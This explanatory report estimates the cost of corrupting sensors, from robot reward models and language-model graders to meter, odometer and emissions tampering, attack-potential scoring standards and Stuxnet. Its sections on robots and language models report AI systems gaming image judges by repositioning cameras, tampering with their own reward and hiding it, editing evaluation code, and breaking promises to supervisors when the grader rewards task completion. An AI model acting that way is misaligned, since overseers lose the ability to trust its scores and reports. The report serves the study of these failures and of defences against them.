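Penalizing the robot for every step is no substitute for a targeted penalty. Luo and colleagues also tried the training recipe published with Robometer, the AI model that scored the images. It deducts reward for each step and ends the attempt once Robometer's confidence in success is high enough. Wrong-drawer failures still rose by 11.1 percentage points. In a related setup, this success test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of real successes, so opening the wrong drawer may often have been a reliable way to stop the deductions.

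### Robots that learn from camera images

In the 2017 experiment with the simulated robot hand, tampering was easier for the learner because the appearance of a grasp earned the same approval from the human judge as a real one and required none of the fine motor skills. *AI Finds A Way* quotes the original team's conclusion that their algorithm was only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

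AI models that score camera images now often replace the human judge, and they can work well. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that a real robot arm trained on such scores improved from 5% to 50% success on a pick-and-place task, and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer.

Policies can also learn to exploit these models during training. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes robot policies trained with GPT-5 and Gemini models as judges. Many of these policies reliably earned high progress scores but almost never completed the task. They learned to place the camera or the objects so that the judge confidently reported success. This is probably the closest published result on camera-based rewards to a robot corrupting its own sensor, because moving the camera changes what the sensor can record. Arranging the objects to look right is source manipulation.

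Newer judges also make mistakes that training could exploit. In one attempt in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a robot releases a product into the wrong basket, yet Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both report continued progress, and Opus reports full progress. An example with a blocked view is more reassuring. A robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, but its wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and doesn't show the placement. From this view, most of the judges withhold the credit they give when a front camera shows every step. If this holds more generally, a robot would gain little by hiding a failure from the camera, and would have to create the appearance of success.

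Luo and colleagues removed the gain from a misleading image instead of making the image harder to produce. After each simulated attempt, their software puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, redraws the scene and has Robometer score the new images. If the instruction was to open the middle drawer, opening the upper one then earns nothing. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original scores. The two sets of policies succeeded about equally often. The method needs a simulator that tracks the position of every object, so it does not carry over directly to training on a real robot.

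Little is known about how much training it takes to exploit a given judge. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour and found no shared benchmark for how far training can go before the score stops reflecting performance on the task. Measuring this would come close to giving a cost to corrupt for a learning system. One possible unit is the statistical distance between the trained policy and the original one, since Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures grew with this distance throughout training.

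Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last versions of a policy with both the judge used in training and a panel of other judges. If the training judge's score rises by 0.4 and the panel's by 0.1, the panel's scores support only a quarter of the apparent improvement. The comparison would miss a false image that every judge misreads, a problem that also arises when all of a system's measurements agree.

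### Language models and their graders

The evidence on language models concerns software only. In an early demonstration, *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist. It then gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that determined its reward. The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%) and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to in 100,000 trials. The setup was artificial because Anthropic told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden space for planning. The study showed that a model can progress from milder cheating to reward tampering without being directly trained to tamper, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

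Newer evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, the program that scores its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. A model that follows its developers should become more honest after training on the first set of documents, whereas a model that follows its grader should become less honest.

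The test required each model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

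Similar tests with harmless choices of coding style also showed an upward trend on average, though the increase was uncertain on some tasks. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. The gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for this model and 33 for the original model.

These findings suggest that a model's behaviour can depend on what it has learned about its grader. If this also holds for machines with sensors, a secret inspection would not deter such a model in advance, although a low score afterwards could still discourage the behaviour.

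Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how much running time one defence adds. They asked agents built on two small language models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, to improve the test scores of machine learning programs. The agents tried to change the evaluation code in half of the episodes. These attempts succeeded when the score came from the code the agents could edit, but never when it came from a protected copy elsewhere. Using the protected copy raised the median running time by about 25–31%. For a control agent that made no edits, full protection added only about 2%.

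The attempt rate is hard to interpret because Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation code as an attempt, whatever the reason. They also ran two versions of the agent equally often, so a rate of exactly one half could mean that one version always made such edits and the other never did. The overhead of protection is more informative, but it applies only to the program that calculates the score.

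### Whether a price in money applies

A robot in training has no money to spend, so it is unclear whether a cost in dollars means anything for it. It may, because somebody pays for the robot's practice. A single training run in the drawer experiment took 5,040 simulated attempts. On a real robot, each attempt would use staff time, electricity and parts, and an operator could add up the cost of learning a trick. Some AI agents also control a budget. A trading agent that can hire people or buy services could pay for tampering much as an outsider would, so the outsider's price would apply to it fairly directly.

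The operator already pays for the practice that teaches the robot its task, so if the robot discovers a way to tamper during that practice, the discovery adds little or no expense. A robot that works in a locked building is also already inside, while getting in may be an outsider's largest expense. But an outsider can buy a cheap tool that a robot arm bolted to a table has no way to obtain. The cost to an outsider can therefore be far higher or far lower than the difficulty for the robot would suggest.

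This objection seems to rule out using the dollar figure for a robot that learns from its own sensors, but the list of tampering methods the figure is based on is still useful. For each method, an operator can ask whether the robot could carry it out with the movements and objects available to it, how many steps that would take, and how much reward the robot would give up in the meantime.

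## Scoring the difficulty of tampering by expert judgement

Once an operator has listed the ways to tamper with a sensor, someone has to judge how hard each one is. Security evaluators have a standard method for this. They assign points, rather than dollar costs, to the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires, and call the total its attack potential. The method is part of the international standard ISO/IEC 18045, and Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) describes it in a free edition.

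European authorities have adapted the method to instruments that determine what people pay, such as electricity meters, scales and taximeters. Esche and Thiel proposed the adaptation in 2015 in *Software Risk Assessment for Measuring Instruments in Legal Metrology*. They reported that Germany alone had 130 million such instruments, used in transactions worth about €157 billion a year.

### The five factors

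The current version is WELMEC's *Software Examination by Means of Risk Assessment* (2026), published in June. WELMEC is the association of Europe's legal metrology authorities, which regulate measurements used in trade. Its points are the same as those in ISO/IEC 18045:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under a day 0; under a week 1; under two weeks 2; under a month 4; under two, three, four, five or six months 7, 10, 13, 15 or 17; longer 19 |
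| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke tools 9 |

WELMEC defines a layman as someone who can browse the web, a proficient attacker as someone who can find and use specialised software, and an expert as someone who can write such software. A manual that comes only with the instrument counts as restricted knowledge, and a password set by an inspector counts as critical knowledge. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how likely someone is to notice.

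The factors can partly replace one another. For example, an expert may need a week for something that would take a layman months. Under Common Criteria, evaluators are supposed to use the less "expensive" combination. Scoring an attack therefore involves a small version of the search used to find the cost to corrupt a sensor, which is the cost of the cheapest route.

### From points to a pass mark

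WELMEC converts the total into a probability score, from 1 for a very unlikely attack to 5 for a very likely one. The assessor then multiplies this score by an impact factor, which is 1 if the attack affects many measurements and ⅓ if the attacker has to repeat it by hand for each one. The product, rounded to a whole number, is the risk score. A companion guide, WELMEC's *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026), gives the highest risk score allowed in each of six classes, A to F. With an impact factor of 1, the conversion works as follows:

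| Total points | Probability score | Risk score | Classes that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 5 | 5 | A |
| 10–13 | 4 | 4 | A, B |
| 14–19 | 3 | 3 | A to C |
| 20–24 | 2 | 2 | A to D |
| 25 or more | 1 | 1 | all |

Class C is the default, and WELMEC doesn't expect to put any instrument in class A. Class C requires protection against changes made with simple tools such as text editors, and class D against changes made with software development tools. Class E adds an inspection of the source code. Manufacturers have to score attacks only if their design isn't on a list of accepted designs, and an independent examiner then checks their scores.

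In WELMEC's main worked example, the parts of an instrument send each other encrypted settings, and an attacker tries to break the encryption and send false ones. The attack takes an expert (6 points) a few days (1) and requires restricted knowledge (3) and a specialised tool (4). The window of opportunity is difficult (10) because the attacker can change the data only during transmission. The total of 24 points gives a probability score of 2. An attacker who has the key can falsify all later settings, so the impact factor is 1 and the risk score is 2. The design passes in class D but would fail in class E.

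This result depends on the 10 points for access, which are hard to justify. WELMEC reserves that score for attacks that require direct access for more than a month and that someone will very probably detect, yet the example allows only a few days for the work. With 4 points for moderate access, the total would be 18 and the risk score 3, which is too high for class D. The example also mixes up two ciphers. Its text describes RC5, which uses a single secret key, but its table describes an attack on RSA, which uses a public and a private key.

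At the other extreme, a user guesses an instrument's four-digit administrator password by trying every combination. At ten seconds a try, all 10,000 combinations take about 28 hours, which scores 1 point for time. The user needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment and already has unlimited access, so the total is 1 and the probability score is 5. If the password protects settings that affect every measurement, the risk score is also 5, and the design fails in every class that WELMEC expects to use. Two more digits would raise the time score to 13 points, because trying a million combinations at the same speed takes 116 days.

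Common Criteria has a similar example in which the system locks a terminal after repeated wrong guesses. An attacker can still try 60 numbers an hour and succeeds after about 42 hours on average. The total is again 1, so a sensible precaution may not raise the score.

The impact factor suits a shop scale better than a sensor that settles a bet. An attack that someone must repeat by hand for each measurement can have a risk score of at most 2, since 5 × ⅓ rounds to 2, so it passes in class D however easy it is. This is reasonable if each false reading is worth a few cents, but if a contract pays out on the day's highest temperature, one false reading can be worth the whole payout.

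### Combining the steps of an attack

Many attacks have several steps, and attackers often have a choice of routes. Security analysts draw these as an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. In *Representation of Attacker Motivation in Software Risk Assessment Using Attack Probability Trees*, Esche, Grasso Toro and Thiel developed a scored version for measuring instruments, and WELMEC has adopted it.

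The assessor scores only the simplest steps and works upwards. Where any one of several branches is enough (OR), the assessor keeps the five scores of the branch with the lowest total, because the attacker can take the easiest route. Where the attacker must complete every step (AND), the assessor takes the highest score for each factor. For example, if one step requires an expert and another a layman, the whole attack requires an expert. When the steps require both hardware and software skills, the assessor adds the expertise scores, up to a maximum of 8. The same rule applies to equipment, with a maximum of 9.

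WELMEC illustrates this with a taximeter, which counts pulses from a generator at the car's wheel. The attacker can either feed in extra pulses or install a different generator, and both require access to the line that carries the pulses. WELMEC suggests that a countermeasure could target this shared step, but gives no scores.

The shared step is a good choice, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that gaining access requires a proficient attacker (3) and a moderate window of opportunity (4), and that the first route requires nothing harder, so it scores 7. The second route has the same window (4) but needs an expert instead (6), as well as a few days (1), restricted knowledge (3) and a specialised tool (4), so it scores 18. The whole tree scores 7. Blocking only the second route leaves that score at 7, and blocking only the first raises it to 18, because the attacker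 can switch to the other route. Making access difficult adds 6 points to both routes.

In this example, blocking the first route completely raises the total more than making access difficult, which raises it only to 13. But defending the shared step covers both routes, so a defender can keep strengthening that defence without the attacker gaining by switching routes. Under the AND rule, however, restricting access to the shared step further adds nothing if the other steps already require equally difficult access.

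The combined time score is less reliable. WELMEC describes the time points as logarithmic, and so treats the longest step as a good approximation of the total time. But between one month and four, the points rise linearly, by 3 for each extra month. An attack with two three-month steps scores 10 points for time, while a single six-month step would score 17. The error makes the attack look easier than it is, which is safer for an operator than the reverse.

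Securing a step that several attack routes share protects only against the routes in the attack tree. Someone who changes the thing being measured doesn't need access to the cable. WELMEC's example of an attack outside its standard list is fake visual input to an optical length measurement, and it requires manufacturers to consider such additional attacks only from class D upwards. An instrument in the default class could therefore pass without anyone having scored how hard it is to manipulate what the instrument measures.

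### Does motivation belong in the score?

WELMEC also lets manufacturers take account of how much an attacker would want to succeed. They score three things from 0 to 3:

- Benefit scores 3 if the attacker gains nothing and 0 if the attacker could live on the proceeds.
- Risk of suspicion scores 3 if only one person would benefit and 0 if anyone could.
- Punishment scores 3 for a long prison term and 0 for a small fine.

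The sum ranges from 0 for strong motivation to 9 for weak motivation, and sets the minimum score for both expertise and equipment. If it is 6, neither factor may score less than 6 for any attack on that instrument. Esche and Thiel introduced this idea in *Incorporating a Measure for Attacker Motivation into Software Risk Assessment* (2016), where they ran a short experiment before choosing between two ways of including motivation.

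The floor can turn a failing design into a passing one. A small benefit (2), a single obvious suspect (3) and a short prison term (2) give a floor of 7. The four-digit password then scores 1 + 7 + 7 = 15 instead of 1. Its risk score falls from 5 to 3 and it passes in class C, although a layman can still guess it in at most 28 hours.

This mixes difficulty with deterrence. In the inequality *G* < *C* + *qL*, the original five factors estimate the cost *C*, while the three motivation scores roughly correspond to the gain *G*, the chance of punishment *q* and its severity *L*. WELMEC also adds the scores for suspicion and punishment together instead of multiplying them, even though a severe punishment has no deterrent effect if there is no chance of being caught.

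WELMEC has some reason to use a floor, since it is estimating how likely an attack is and people with little to gain are presumably less likely to try. But the floor most affects attacks that require no skill, which even a weakly motivated person could carry out. If an attack already requires an expert and bespoke software, the floor of 6 doesn't change its score.

Common Criteria takes motivation into account but gives it no points, on the grounds that motivation is a poor guide to the probability of an attack except at the extremes, and that the value of a target is subjective. WELMEC does score motivation, but its examiners have little basis for rejecting a score, because WELMEC tells them that "there is no wrong motivation score" and that the important thing is to document the choice.

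Low motivation can also count twice. WELMEC suggests that its working groups use the motivation score when assigning a type of instrument to a risk class. An instrument that people have little motivation to tamper with could then get both a more lenient limit and a higher total. To estimate the cost to corrupt a sensor, it seems better to leave out the floor and compare the result with the gain separately. This applies even more to a robot trained on the sensor's readings, since the prospect of prison doesn't affect its reward.

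### How far assessors agree

The best evidence on how well experts' scores agree comes from *Formalization of Software Risk Assessment Results in Legal Metrology* (Esche, Salwiczek and Grasso Toro, 2019), which compared five European bodies that approve measuring instruments. After a training exercise, the bodies scored two imaginary instruments, a complex weighing system that processes its data in the cloud and a simple truck weighbridge. For each instrument, they considered one attacker who introduces false results and another who changes the software, though not every body assessed every case.

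For false results in the cloud system, the five risk scores were 4, 1, 4, 4 and 3. For changes to its software, four bodies gave scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3, which cover the full scale. The bodies agreed more on the weighbridge, with scores of 1, 3, 3 and 3 for false results and 1, 3 and 3 for changed software.

The differences were large enough to change decisions. Under the current limit for class C, three of the five bodies would have rejected the cloud system because of false results, and the other two would have accepted it. All five would have accepted the weighbridge in class C, but only one would have accepted it in class D.

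Much of the disagreement was about which attack to score. One body assumed the attacker would make a small change to the cloud system's software, while another assumed a complete replacement, which takes more time and skill. Esche and colleagues partly blame vague descriptions of the threats. Because each body chose its own attacks, the comparison can't show how closely their scores would agree for the same attack.

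Averaging the scores would be a mistake if the aim is to find the easiest attack. If one assessor finds an easy attack that the others missed, its result should stand unless they can show that the attack would fail. For the cloud system's software, that means using the risk score of 5. Having several independent assessors is useful even when they disagree, because one may find an attack that the others miss.

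Esche and colleagues responded with a template that includes scored reference attacks and requires assessors to describe each attack and justify every score. They don't expect it to guarantee uniform results, but it should make clear what the assessors disagree about. When they published, WELMEC's software group was testing the template in a second round.

### Vehicles, industrial plants and tamper-resistant boxes

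ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, lists the same five factors as one way to rate how feasible an attack is. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, uses four security levels instead of a point total. The levels range from protection against accidental violations to protection against highly motivated attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills. They combine motivation with ability, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a particular attack.

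The EU's scale for tamper-resistant hardware is more useful for physical sensors. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, issued the current version, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), in February. In December, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added it to the documents that apply to EU security certification. The scale covers products such as payment terminals and the motion sensors of tachographs, the devices that record how long truck drivers spend at the wheel.

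ENISA scores each attack twice, once for identification (working out the attack and demonstrating it) and once for exploitation (a different person repeating it on another device by following written instructions). The two scores correspond roughly to the fixed cost *F* and the recurring cost *v* of tampering. For example, more than a month of work scores 5 points for identification and 7 for exploitation. The scale also has a sixth factor for the number and type of sample devices the attacker needs.

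Evaluators add the identification and exploitation scores, and a device counts as highly resistant if the total is at least 35. The total doesn't show how easy an attack is to repeat. An attack that scores 22 for identification and 7 for exploitation has a total of 29, which counts as moderate resistance, but someone who gets hold of the instructions faces only the exploitation step, which scored 7. For a sensor that many people have a reason to falsify, the exploitation score is probably more important.

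### Turning points into a cost

Attacks with the same point total can differ widely in cost. Up to three months of work by a layman scores 10 points, and so does a day's work by an expert with a specialised tool. ENISA counts a month as 180 working hours and a day as 8. At assumed wages of $20 an hour for the layman and $100 for the expert, the layman's labour costs up to $10,800 and the expert's costs $800, plus the price of the tool.

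An operator can still use the five separate scores as a list of things to price. Labour and equipment have market prices. Inside knowledge and access are harder to price, because their price may be whatever bribe a particular employee would accept. The total score alone gives little basis for a price, and Common Criteria warns that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

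The scale is also too coarse for attacks where large sums are at stake. WELMEC assigns the same probability score to every total from 25 to the maximum of 57. An attack that scores 25 may be far too expensive for someone hoping to save on a taxi fare but worthwhile for someone who stands to gain $10 million.

The scores are also based on people doing the work. ENISA makes one allowance for machines: it divides the time an attack runs unattended by three, because a computer can work 24 hours a day instead of 8. Neither ENISA nor WELMEC makes a similar allowance for AI that supplies expertise. If an AI tool enabled a layman to do the expert's part in WELMEC's encryption example, the total would fall from 24 to 18 and the risk score would rise from 2 to 3. The design would fail in class D without any change to the instrument.

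An old score may overstate how hard an attack is now, because new tools can make the attack easier. Assessors can account for this by repeating the scoring, since Common Criteria already recognises that freely available tools can replace expertise. The European Commission's rules allow a certified product to be reassessed when the threats to it change, and the certification body must withdraw the certificate if the product fails. ENISA likewise expects to revise its equipment ratings as tools become cheaper and easier to obtain.

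The points for time, access and equipment don't apply directly to a robot trained on the sensor's readings, but ENISA's distinction between identification and exploitation does. Once one robot has learned how to tamper with the sensor, an operator who copies its policy to other robots may spread that ability with almost no extra effort.

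## What tampering has cost in recorded cases and tests

Some tampering has a going price because people pay others to do it. Courts, police and government studies have recorded what customers paid for falsified electricity meters, odometers and emission controls, and often what they stood to gain. These prices cover more than equipment, including what a technician charges for risking prison.

### Electricity meters

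In May 2010 the FBI warned American utilities about meter fraud in Puerto Rico. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2012), which obtained the FBI bulletin, people charged $300 to $1,000 to alter a home meter and about $3,000 for a commercial one. An altered meter typically cut the bill by 50–75%. A household with a $200 monthly bill would save $100 to $150 a month, enough to recover even the $1,000 price in seven to ten months.

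The FBI believed the sellers were employees of the utility and former employees of the manufacturer. Their equipment cost about $400, or $4 per meter for someone who altered a hundred. Nearly all of what they charged therefore covered knowledge, access, the risk of arrest and profit.

Prices in Malta were higher. The Malta Independent's *Technicians paid between €1,200 and €5,200 to install tampered meters* (2014) reports court testimony from customers who had paid those sums to middlemen and to employees of Enemalta, the national electricity company. The customer who paid the most had been approached by a middleman at his pastry shop. He may have paid more because commercial meters are harder to alter, or because sellers charged according to how much the customer would save. If sellers did charge that way, the price was well above their own cost and gives only an upper limit on what tampering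 costs an insider.

Some customers seem to have lost money by tampering. MaltaToday's *Fourteen Enemalta clients charged with stealing €93,000 in electricity* lists the alleged thefts of 13 customers who pleaded not guilty, which range from €144 to €19,849. Four are below €1,200, the lowest price for a tampered meter in the testimony. If the figures are right and these four customers paid the usual price, they spent more than they saved even before any fine, perhaps because Enemalta found the meters too soon. Customers pay in advance for false readings that have to last for months or years, so the price of a tampered meter is hard to judge without an estimate of how long the tampering will go unnoticed.

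In September 2014, The Malta Independent (2014) reported a government claim that about 1,000 tampered meters had cost taxpayers up to €30 million in one year. That would be up to about €30,000 per meter, more than the largest theft on MaltaToday's list and over four times the list's average. The people charged may not have been typical, but the claim looks too high to use as an estimate of what a customer gained.

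Malta also raised its penalty, so that a thief would pay for the stolen electricity plus a fine of twice its value. This makes the punishment *L* equal to 3*G* in the inequality *G* < *C* + *qL*. Even if tampering were free, it would lose money on average once the chance of punishment exceeded one in three. For someone who pays €1,200 for a tampered meter and steals €5,000 of electricity, the threshold is about one in four.

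The sellers also risked punishment. One former technician received two and a half years in prison and a €10,000 fine after admitting that he took bribes, according to MaltaToday's *Former Enemalta technician jailed over smart meter rigging*. The price a customer pays has to compensate the seller for that risk, but it doesn't include the customer's own risk of punishment.

The Maltese prices come from a scheme that the authorities uncovered, so they are weak evidence of what unnoticed tampering costs. The Puerto Rican evidence is somewhat better, because the utility found that about 10% of the meters it spot-checked had been altered, so much of the tampering had gone unnoticed until then.

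### Odometers

Rolling back a car's odometer is cheap compared with the gain. *Research for TRAN Committee* (Pastori and Vergnani, 2017), a study for the European Parliament, puts the price of a rollback device at a few hundred euros and the seller's possible margin at several thousand euros per car. A dealer can presumably use the device on many cars.

American estimates of the gain from rolling back an odometer vary. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, found in its *Preliminary Report* (2002) that buyers overpaid by an average of $2,336 in about 452,000 cases a year. Carfax, which sells vehicle histories, gives a more recent average of $3,300, according to ABC11's *Odometer fraud on the rise, costing NC used car buyers thousands*. Wisconsin's Division of Motor Vehicles identified nearly 6,000 rolled-back vehicles in 2024 and a loss of $37 million, or about $6,200 each. Its investigators may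 be more likely to catch large rollbacks, which would raise their average.

Buyers' suspicion of fraud may not reduce the incentive to commit it. Pastori and Vergnani describe a model in which a car is worth *p*, a false mileage raises its apparent value to *p* + *y*, and a wary buyer deducts *x* for the risk. A dishonest seller then receives *p* + *y* − *x* and an honest one *p* − *x*. As long as buyers can't tell the two apart, both sellers lose *x*, and tampering still earns the dishonest one an extra *y*.

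Belgium reduced odometer fraud by introducing a register that collects mileage readings, including those from maintenance visits, and requiring sellers to give buyers a certificate. The share of Belgian-registered cars with manipulated readings fell from 8.6% in 2006 to 0.2% two years later, according to the organisation that runs the register. Odometers were no harder to alter, and rollback devices cost the same as before. But a reading below the last registered one now revealed the tampering, so it was harder to give a large false reading at a low risk of detection.

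The figures count only manipulations that the register could reveal. A seller can still turn the odometer back to just above the last registered value, or tamper before the first entry. In many EU countries the first compulsory inspection comes four years after registration, and if the seller has rolled back the odometer by then, the inspector records the false mileage as official. Pastori and Vergnani cite estimates that 30–50% of cars in cross-border sales had been tampered with, compared with 5–12% in domestic sales.

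Legal risk differs greatly between countries. In 2018, the European Parliament's *Odometer manipulation in motor vehicles* found that 26 member states prohibited tampering but only six treated it as a criminal offence. Penalties ranged from a €226 fine in Slovakia to two years in prison in France, according to EU Reporter. A seller with a €3,000 margin and a €300 device would still profit in Slovakia even if fined every time, provided the sale stood, but in France the risk of prison could far outweigh the profit.

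### Emission controls

Truck owners can save money by falsifying the readings that their exhaust systems depend on. *Tampering of Emission Controls and Countermeasures* (Kontses and Samaras, 2022) presents results from DIAS, an EU-funded project against such tampering. An owner can save more than €2,000 per truck per year by not buying urea, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and more than €1,500 by not replacing a particle filter. One type of tampering costs from €20 but has reliability problems. Another, which experienced tamperers use, costs from €200. At €200, the savings on urea would pay for the tampering in about five weeks.

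These are starting prices, and the products often work badly. DIAS tested 42 commercial devices and services and five homemade devices. About half triggered fault codes, warning lights or the restrictions meant to make a driver get the vehicle repaired. If each purchase has an even chance of working and the buyer pays again after each failure, the average cost of getting one that works is €400 instead of €200, which is still far below the gain.

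A larger omission from the price is the work of developing the method. Kontses and Samaras report that tamperers need "some years" to find a reliable way to tamper with a new vehicle model. The seller can spread this fixed cost over many trucks, so a customer pays little more than the recurring cost. A tamperer cannot spread it this way for an instrument of which only a few exist, such as a custom sensor in a single factory, so the price of tampering with a common truck would be a poor estimate of the cost of tampering with that instrument.

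CORDIS's *Improved controls against vehicle emissions tampering* notes that the people who tamper are often the vehicles' owners, so their access is also free, like that of a robot working next to its own sensors.

### Laboratory tests of motion and position sensors

Researchers who demonstrate attacks usually report what their equipment cost, which can be very little. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) used a $5 device to add thousands of false steps to a fitness tracker's count. The tracker relied on an accelerometer, a motion sensor that drones and walking robots also use to keep their balance. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) built equipment for about $223 that could give a car's navigation system a false position. In a driving simulator, 38 of 40 participants followed the resulting false directions to the wrong destination.

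Neither sum includes the researchers' time. If three people worked for four months at an assumed $8,000 each per month, their labour cost $96,000, or about 430 times the price of the navigation equipment. Someone who repeats a published attack avoids most of that work, so the equipment price is closer to the cost of repeating an attack than to the cost of developing one. But that price excludes travel, access, failed attempts and the risk of arrest.

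Sensors are also easier to attack in a laboratory, where researchers choose the device, can get as close as they like, and can try as often as necessary without a guard interrupting them. They are also more likely to publish successful attacks than failed ones. The driving study tested people who did not know the area, and a driver on a familiar route would probably have noticed the wrong turn. A low equipment price shows that hardware costs will not keep attackers away, but not that the whole attack is cheap.

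### False readings at a uranium enrichment plant

The best-known industrial case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. While interfering with the machines, it sent the control system recordings of normal sensor readings, so the operators saw nothing wrong.

Nobody has published Stuxnet's budget, but Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) estimated from the code that the work could have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. At an assumed $15,000 a month, those 30 to 60 months of labour would have cost $450,000 to $900,000. This excludes gathering intelligence about the plant and getting the software inside, either of which may have cost more.

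Ralph Langner, a control-systems specialist, estimated in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. He argued that the developers would have needed a working copy of the plant's equipment to test the most heavily disguised part. If he is right, the cost depended more on how much risk of detection the attackers would accept than on the damage they wanted to do.

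A state trying to delay a nuclear programme will spend far more than a shopkeeper trying to lower an electricity bill. The cost of Stuxnet therefore gives a rough idea of what one well-funded group was willing to pay, but it may have been possible to produce false readings at that plant for much less.

### Rewards for finding a flaw

Recorded cases give prices only for systems that someone has already attacked. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Stuart Schechter proposed a way to estimate the price in advance. He defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it, and suggested that a company could measure this by offering a reward. The company can raise the reward until someone claims it, at which point the cost to break was probably no higher than the reward.

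Software companies now routinely make such offers through bug bounties, in which they promise to pay anyone who reports a flaw that meets their rules. Apple raised its top reward to $2 million in October 2025, for attacks comparable to those of commercial spyware. Brokers who buy flaws for resale also advertise prices. One of them, Zerodium, offered up to $2.5 million in 2019 for an attack on Android phones. These are maximum offers, so they don't show what a typical flaw sells for.

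An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence of a high attack cost than it seems. Suppose a company offers $50,000, and each search for a flaw costs $10,000 and has a 50% chance of success. A researcher expects only one in five discoveries to earn the reward, because somebody else may report the flaw first or the company may reject the claim. The expected payment is 0.5 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $5,000, so the search isn't worth the money. An attacker doesn't need to be first or to satisfy the company's rules, and can expect to spend $10,000/0.5 = $20,000 per working flaw. The bounty could therefore stay unclaimed for years even though an attacker can expect to find a working flaw for 40% of that amount.

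People who can already corrupt the system may also prefer exploiting what they know to reporting it for a reward. A $5,000 reward for demonstrating a false reading at the Paris station would have had little appeal for someone who expected to win more than $20,000 by producing one. Insiders can rarely claim rewards for flaws in their own employer's products, yet insiders did much of the meter tampering in Malta and Puerto Rico. Many bounties also exclude physical interference and attempts to bribe or deceive staff, so the fact that one of these goes unclaimed is almost no evidence of what it costs to corrupt a thermometer.

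A bounty for a physical sensor would have to permit the physical attacks that matter, under supervision and preferably where the sensor normally operates. Testing a sample on a laboratory bench would leave out the fence around the instrument. The operator would also need to know how many people tried and for how long, since an offer that nobody took up is hardly a test. DIAS came closer by inviting outside hackers to attack its vehicle protections in May 2021 and March 2022, and it changed its designs after their feedback. Its summary gives no cost for the attacks they tried.

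### Whether AI has made tampering cheaper

AI has made some of the software work in an attack much easier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the most thorough public comparison, examines Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic first gave to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

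The cost of finding new flaws is harder to estimate. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, so some of the increase may reflect higher spending instead of a lower cost per flaw. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the improvement on a fixed budget is unclear, although the model's reports need less human checking.

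All of this evidence concerns software and simulated networks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The simulation closest to a physical sensor is Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. More capable models have followed, so these results probably understate what AI can do now.

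How much AI lowers the cost of corrupting a sensor depends on how much of that cost is software work. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, with $6,000 spent on analysing the device's software and $4,000 on equipment and access. If AI cuts the software cost by 90%, the total falls to $4,600, a saving of 54%. Warming the air around a thermometer requires no software work. AI could still help by suggesting a method or planning the attempt, but the benchmarks do not measure that.

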